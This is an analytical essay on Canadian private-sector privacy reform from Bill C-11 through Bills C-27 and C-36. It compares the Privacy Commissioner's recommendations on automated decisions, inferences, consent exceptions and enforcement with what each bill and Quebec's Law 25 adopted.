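The OPC was especially worried about data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they never deal with. It probably overstated this concern. The OPC itself noted that the section covered collection and use but not disclosure, so it would not let a search engine display its results. For the same reason, a broker could not rely on the section to sell the data, though it could still build profiles.

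Recommendation 14 was to repeal the section. Parliament could then write specific exceptions for activities such as search engines, or adopt the broader exception for legitimate commercial interests that the OPC had proposed in November. The broader exception would keep the OPC's November conditions and would also require that the OPC be able to audit companies proactively.

### Privacy, commerce and the Constitution

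The CPPA's purpose clause, like PIPEDA's, recognized both the individual's right of privacy and organizations' need to use data, but it added a reference to how much of the economy now depends on analysing and exchanging personal data. Therrien thought this shifted the balance further towards business. He wanted rights to prevail when they conflicted with business needs, and gave the example of Clearview AI, which had scraped more than three billion images from the internet to identify strangers in photographs.

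Recommendation 1 was a preamble that called privacy "a basic human right". Recommendation 2 would have rewritten the purpose clause to recognize a "fundamental right of privacy" and to require lawful, fair and proportional use of data. But the proposed clause still listed organizations' needs alongside that right, and neither it nor the preamble stated that rights should prevail in a conflict. Judges would have had to infer that from the word "fundamental" and from the preamble.

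The government said it refused for constitutional reasons. The provinces legislate on property and civil rights, while the federal Parliament regulates trade and commerce. If the CPPA's main purpose were to protect a human right, a court might decide that Parliament had no power to pass it. This question particularly interested Quebec, which was then revising its own privacy law. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc Québécois, a party that defends Quebec's interests in Ottawa, supported the bill but hoped it would not intrude on provincial powers, according to openparliament.ca.

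In November, Therrien cited a recent Supreme Court judgment upholding the federal Genetic Non-Discrimination Act as evidence that Parliament can protect privacy under any of its powers, including trade and commerce. That reads the judgment too broadly, because the court upheld the Act under Parliament's power over criminal law.

The OPC made a better argument in May, that a law mainly about trade can also protect privacy, even as a human right. Courts classify a law by its dominant purpose (its "pith and substance"), so the OPC's preamble stated that the law's objective was to promote electronic commerce by assuring people that companies would respect their rights online. The OPC added that the Supreme Court had found laws without preambles harder to classify, so including one would make the CPPA safer from constitutional challenge.

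This is a plausible answer, although it treats the human right partly as a means to commercial ends. The OPC also argued that its amendments were likely constitutional because they kept a structure that Parliament had already approved in PIPEDA. That argument is weak, since Parliament can't settle the limits of its own powers, and the OPC acknowledged doubts about PIPEDA's constitutional basis.

### The tribunal and the wait for a fine

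Under the bill, the Commissioner could order a company to stop any violation of the CPPA's privacy rules, but he could not fine it. For a short list of violations, he could recommend a penalty to the new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, which would decide whether to impose one. The list left out the rules on accountability, the exceptions to consent, and the form and validity of consent. A company that broke those rules would face a fine only if it then knowingly defied an order and a criminal court convicted it.

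The OPC estimated how many years each route would take from the original complaint:

| Stage | Most violations under the bill | Listed violations under the bill | OPC penalties, no tribunal | Settlement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC investigation and inquiry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appeal to the tribunal | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Federal Court review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Time to obey the order | 0.5 | – | – | – |
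| Criminal investigation | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Prosecutors' decision | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Trial | 1 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **5** | **3.5** | **2** |

These projections come from an interested party, since the OPC was asking for the power to impose penalties itself. Its news release compared about seven years under the bill with a maximum of two under its own proposal. That is misleading because the longer figure is for a company that fights at every stage, while the shorter one is for a company that settles. If the company fights in both cases, the projections are 7.5 years under the bill and 3.5 under the OPC's proposal.

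The estimates also suggest that the short list added more to the wait than the tribunal did. Extending penalties to all violations while keeping the tribunal would have cut the wait from 7.5 years to 5, and removing the tribunal would have saved another year and a half. Recommendation 38 would have broadened the list, with an optional warning notice for companies that had broken a vague rule. Recommendation 36 would have abolished the tribunal and let the OPC impose penalties. If Parliament kept the tribunal, the OPC wanted judges to make up a majority of its members and appeals to go straight to the Federal Court of Appeal.

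The government defended the tribunal mainly on grounds of fairness. Bains promised a stronger Commissioner with "appropriate checks and balances", and clear, flexible rules that would give businesses the certainty to innovate. He also expected a tribunal to be cheaper for small businesses than the courts. Jowhari added that industry feared penalties large enough to close smaller companies, and that separating penalties from the Commissioner's other work would add care to the process.

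The Bar Association's section objected that the bill made the Commissioner an adviser, complainant, investigator and judge. It thought one office could not fairly do all four jobs, and it wanted the tribunal to issue the orders as well as the penalties.

The OPC replied that the Federal Court already reviewed its decisions, and that in almost 40 years the court had found only once that the OPC had breached natural justice, the basic rules of a fair hearing. It also pointed to regulators elsewhere that separate investigators from adjudicators within one office. The second answer is more convincing, because the OPC built its record mostly while making recommendations that companies could ignore, and that record is weak evidence of how it would handle a $10 million penalty.

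But the OPC had a good argument that a company has less reason to settle if it can wait and appeal, first to a tribunal and then to a court, than if it expects the regulator to fine it. The bill made this worse by ruling out settlements once the OPC had opened a formal inquiry.

The bill required only one of the tribunal's three to six members to have experience in privacy law, which worried the Business Council and the Conservative MP James Cumming. Brian Masse of the left-wing New Democratic Party warned that the tribunal could overturn the Commissioner's decisions and that cases might drag on until they no longer mattered.

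The Business Council nonetheless considered the bill "a significant improvement over PIPEDA". It wanted lower penalties and noted that the bill's maximums of 3% and 5% of global revenue exceeded the GDPR's 2% and 4%. However, European regulators can impose the 4% penalty themselves, while the Canadian 5% penalty required a criminal conviction.

The council also wanted to remove people's right to sue because it feared that this right could lead to "company-ending" lawsuits. The bill allowed a lawsuit only after a final finding that the company had broken the law, which might take years. The OPC had left lawsuits out of its November recommendations, but it now asked Parliament to make it easier to sue. Under recommendation 41, people would still have to complain to the OPC first, but they could go to court once it had reported or declined to investigate, or after six months without a result.

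It is hard to defend calling the bill's enforcement provisions "a step back". PIPEDA gave the Commissioner no power to issue orders, and even a slow process for imposing large fines was more than it provided for most violations. The description fits the bill's consent rules much better, because they removed protections that people already had.

MPs never voted on the OPC's amendments. They began debating the bill at second reading on November 24, 2020 and resumed on March 26, 2021, but it did not pass that stage, so no committee could study it clause by clause. According to a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill died on August 15, 2021, when the government dissolved Parliament for an election.

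## What later bills adopted, 2022 to 2026

Quebec passed its own privacy reform, Bill 64, in September 2021, a month after Bill C-11 died. Now known as Law 25, it amended the province's privacy act for businesses, and its rules on automated decisions took effect two years later. The OPC had drawn on Bill 64 for its 2020 proposals, but Quebec kept a limit that the OPC had rejected.

Section 12.1 of the amended act covers only decisions based *exclusively* on automated processing. A company that makes such a decision must tell the person it was automated no later than when it informs them of the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used, the person's right to correct that information, and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

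Quebec gives people most of what the OPC wanted for automated decisions, but only if no human took part. Suppose the lender in the loan example were a Quebec finance company. If its software had refused the loan on its own, the applicant would learn that at once, and she could ask for the reasons and show that the missed payment wasn't hers. But a clerk approved the refusal, so the company could argue that section 12.1 doesn't apply.

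Quebec was stricter about prevention. It requires companies to assess the privacy impact of any project to acquire, develop or overhaul a system that handles personal information, even if the project doesn't look risky. The provincial regulator can impose penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling Cofone recommended to the OPC.

### Bill C-27

The federal government tried again on June 16, 2022, with Bill C-27, which contained a revised CPPA, the tribunal from Bill C-11 and a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). According to the law firm WeirFoulds, AIDA would have required risk assessments, bias mitigation and public reporting for "high-impact" AI systems, and enforced these requirements through ministerial orders and AI-specific offences. Therrien had proposed doing much of this through privacy law alone.

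The new CPPA would have fixed the worst problem with Bill C-11's right to an explanation. A company would have had to give the type of personal information it used, where that information came from, and the reasons or principal factors behind the result, so a bank could no longer have told the loan applicant only that its model predicted a default. The right applied only to decisions that could have a "significant impact", which excluded decisions such as the order in which a website displayed shoes.

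The bill also dropped the exception for companies that had no direct relationship with a person. It added an exception for legitimate interests instead, one of the two replacements Therrien had suggested in 2021.

The bill still contained no right to contest a decision. In committee, an MP contrasted it with Quebec's law, which the MP said lets people oppose an automated system or have its decision reviewed (openparliament.ca). Quebec's law does offer a review, but it gives no right to refuse automation. A witness said that people whose credit card applications are rejected may not know that software was involved, so they wouldn't know to ask for an explanation (openparliament.ca). The witness wanted companies to be required to tell them.

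Philippe Dufresne, Therrien's successor as Commissioner, was much more favourable to Bill C-27 than Therrien had been to Bill C-11. In a submission to the Commons industry committee, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) called the new bill "in many ways, an improvement" over both PIPEDA and Bill C-11, and made fifteen recommendations. Several were milder versions of Therrien's requests. Dufresne wanted privacy by design, privacy impact assessments for high-risk projects, and purposes that were "specific and explicit". He also asked for a quicker and cheaper review of the Commissioner's decisions, but did not repeat Therrien's request that Parliament abolish the tribunal.

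Dufresne's first recommendation was to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. The bill's English preamble referred to privacy "interests", while the French one referred to a right. The preamble also belonged to the bill as a whole, so the enacted CPPA would not have included it. The OPC wanted the word "fundamental" in both the preamble and the purpose clause, and argued that this would not endanger the law's constitutional validity. It thought privacy should prevail in the rare cases of unavoidable conflict with commerce, but it did not include that in its proposed wording.

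The eighth recommendation would have extended explanations to all predictions, recommendations, decisions and profiling. This would have helped people whom a company profiles without making an obviously important decision about them. It would also have again covered trivial cases, such as shoe recommendations. The OPC did not include a right to contest among its fifteen recommendations, although an appendix listed older suggestions about Bill C-11 that it still considered relevant.

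The committee amended the CPPA to describe the right of privacy as fundamental, include inferences in the definition of personal information, and adopt Quebec's more practical test for when data counts as anonymous, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). But the bill died on January 6, 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Fasken's lawyers think that combining privacy reform with the widely criticized AIDA had slowed the reform.

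### Rights and duties in Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA). The bill keeps most of the CPPA and many of the committee's amendments but drops AIDA. The government now plans to regulate AI partly through the PPCDA and partly through chatbot rules in a separate online safety bill, C-34. This plan is closer to Therrien's original idea of using privacy law.

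Section 5 recognizes that people have a "fundamental right of privacy" over their personal information and, in the same sentence, organizations' need to use information, as PIPEDA does. Therrien's 2021 draft also paired the two, so the government has given the OPC roughly the text it asked for on this point. But the bill has no preamble, and it requires the regulator to take into account "economic growth, competition and innovation", the size of companies and Canada's trade obligations, among other factors. A judge who wanted to put privacy first in a close case would find support only in the word "fundamental", and the listed factors could favour the other side.

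The PPCDA would settle the argument over inferences by defining personal information to include information "that is inferred about" an identifiable individual. The online shop's customer could therefore ask to see the prediction that she is about to move house. She could also ask the shop to delete it, for example after withdrawing her consent. The shop could refuse if deletion would harm it unduly and that harm outweighed any harm to her, but it would have to inform the regulator. As under Bill C-11, her right to move data to another company would not cover the prediction.

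For automated decisions, the bill keeps the broad definition, which includes technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, but changes the threshold to a "legal or similarly significant effect", a phrase from the GDPR. Parliament would therefore adopt the GDPR's threshold but not its restriction to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This combination would have solved the main problem with the OPC's 2020 proposal.

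The loan applicant would be covered even though a clerk approved the refusal. If she asked, the bank would have to tell her in plain language what type of information it used, its source, and the "reasons or principal factors" behind the refusal. She could then make written representations to an employee able to review the decision (section 63(6)). This is new in a federal bill, and it resembles Quebec's rule. The OPC's 2020 version had not specified that the employee must be able to review the decision. It's less clear that the employee must answer her with reasons or be someone other than the original clerk.

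The applicant would also have to know that she could ask. Under the bill, the bank must publish a general account of its automated systems. Quebec requires notice to each applicant, but Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a detailed law-firm guide, describes no such duty in the bill. The bill also gives her no right to object to automation.

Enforcement of these rights is weaker than the maximum penalties suggest. The regulator could impose penalties as high as those in Bill C-11, but only for listed violations, and Osler points out that the list omits sections 63 to 71, which contain the rights to an explanation and to make representations. The regulator could penalize a bank for failing to publish its general account, but not for refusing to explain a particular loan decision. The rights that matter most for AI could be enforced only through an order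 and then a criminal court, the slow process that Therrien had criticized in Bill C-11.

The list of violations that can lead to fines did grow in other ways. It now includes using personal information for purposes a reasonable person would not consider appropriate, as Dufresne had asked. A company complying with an approved certification program at the time of the violation would be exempt from these fines, but people could still sue it after a final finding against it. Certification carries the same risk of rubber-stamping that Cofone saw in private audits.

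The bill keeps the consent exception for internal research with de-identified data, and Osler reads that exception as potentially covering machine learning. The legitimate-interests exception would also let companies disclose data, which Bill C-27's version did not. Before using it, a company must complete a privacy impact assessment, and its interest must outweigh any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the person. As in Bill C-11, a reasonable person must expect the activity, and the company may not use the exception to influence someone.

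The ban on influence makes the exception narrower than the OPC's, and Gowling WLG thinks the ban effectively requires express consent for targeted advertising and personalized prices. Selling the shop's predictions to landlords would probably not qualify for the exception either, because customers would not expect it.

Privacy impact assessments (PIAs) are otherwise compulsory only before a company sends personal information outside Canada. A bank that had its customers' consent and kept their data in Canada could build a high-risk lending model without having to do one. Osler's lawyers also list no general duty of privacy by design and no duty to log the data used in automated decisions. A bank would still need some record of its sources to explain why it refused a loan.

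The table compares the three bills, as introduced, with the OPC's November 2020 recommendations. It counts orders and fines as adopted even if a federal regulator other than the OPC would issue them.

| Recommendation | C-11 (2020) | C-27 (2022) | C-36 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law founded on privacy as a human right | Absent | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Inferences expressly covered | Absent | Absent | Adopted |
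| Research exception for de-identified data | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Compatible-purposes exception | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Legitimate-interests exception with a PIA | Absent | Partly adopted | Adopted |
| Rules cover decisions that software only assists | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Meaningful explanation | Partly adopted | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Right to contest | Absent | Absent | Partly adopted |
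| Privacy by design | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Log of data used in automated decisions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Binding orders | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Fines without a separate tribunal | Absent | Absent | Adopted |

### The dispute over the regulator

Therrien wanted the OPC itself to have these powers. Bill C-36 would give them to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and leave the OPC overseeing only the Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions. Bill C-34 would create the commission to police harmful online content, and Bill C-36 would add privacy to its work. Cabinet would appoint the commission's members and designate one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

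That commissioner would investigate companies and issue notices containing a penalty, a proposed order or both. An uncontested notice would take effect. If a company contested a notice, other members of the Commission would review it, and the commissioner could not take part. Either side could then appeal to the Federal Court. This partly answers the Canadian Bar Association's complaint that Bill C-11 made one office investigator and judge, and it resembles the internal separation that the OPC had defended in 2021. The separation would be weak, though, because the Commission would have only about five members, who would be judging a colleague's work.

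In a backgrounder, the Government of Canada (2026) argued that one body for privacy and online safety would make the rules more coherent and let its members share expertise. It cited age checks, synthetic content and children's safety as examples. The two fields do overlap in these areas. For instance, a website that verifies ages has to collect sensitive data, and two regulators might give it conflicting instructions.

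Michael Geist, a law professor and the most prominent critic of the change, pointed out that privacy law also covers banks, airlines, insurers and retailers in matters that have nothing to do with social media. The loan applicant's case, for example, calls for no expertise in online harms. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist (2026) noted that Britain and Australia keep separate regulators for privacy and online safety, which coordinate through joint statements or a memorandum of understanding. This is the best reply to the government's argument, because it suggests that Canada could get much of the coherence without the merger.

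Geist's larger objection is about the new Commission's independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament who is confirmed by both houses and reports directly to them, whereas the new Commission would report through a minister. The campaign group OpenMedia objects that this minister, Solomon, is also responsible for attracting AI investment to Canada. The government's news release called the Commission "arm's-length" (Government of Canada (2026)).

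Geist also asked whether the change might endanger the EU's finding that Canadian law protects data adequately, which allows personal data to flow from Europe to Canadian companies. Appointment by cabinet is unlikely to endanger that finding, because the GDPR lets member states' governments appoint their data protection authorities. But the GDPR also requires those authorities to be free from outside influence. Under the PPCDA, the minister could ask the Commission for guidance and research, and the Commission would have to consult the minister when writing its enforcement guidance. These provisions would not let the minister decide cases, but they would give the minister more access to the regulator than a minister has to the OPC. Even without interference, a regulator that depends on cabinet for reappointment may be slower to challenge the government's AI policy.

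Global News found that some experts praised the proposed regulator while others were worried. David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, discussed his objections with Geist (2026) in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 275*, whose title calls the change "unnecessarily risky policy".

Dufresne was more guarded. In February 2026 he had told MPs, "I need stronger enforcement power. I am optimistic" (openparliament.ca, 2026). On the day the government tabled the bill, he welcomed the stronger powers, the privacy impact assessments and the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right. He only noted that oversight of private-sector privacy would move to another body, and promised to give Parliament his recommendations later (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

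### Progress through Parliament

By late August 2026 the bill was at second reading, but MPs had not begun to debate it, according to the Parliament of Canada. They were due back on September 21. In *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, Rijo (2026) expected the fall session to decide the bill's fate.

Even a quick vote would not change the law soon. The PPCDA depends on the new Commission, so Parliament must also pass Bill C-34. Setting up the Commission could take up to 18 months after royal assent, BetaKit reported. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) estimated that the PPCDA would likely take effect in about 2030. PIPEDA therefore remains in force. Parliament added a data mobility right to it in March 2026, but the Privacy Commissioner still cannot order a company to explain an automated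 decision, nor fine one that refuses.
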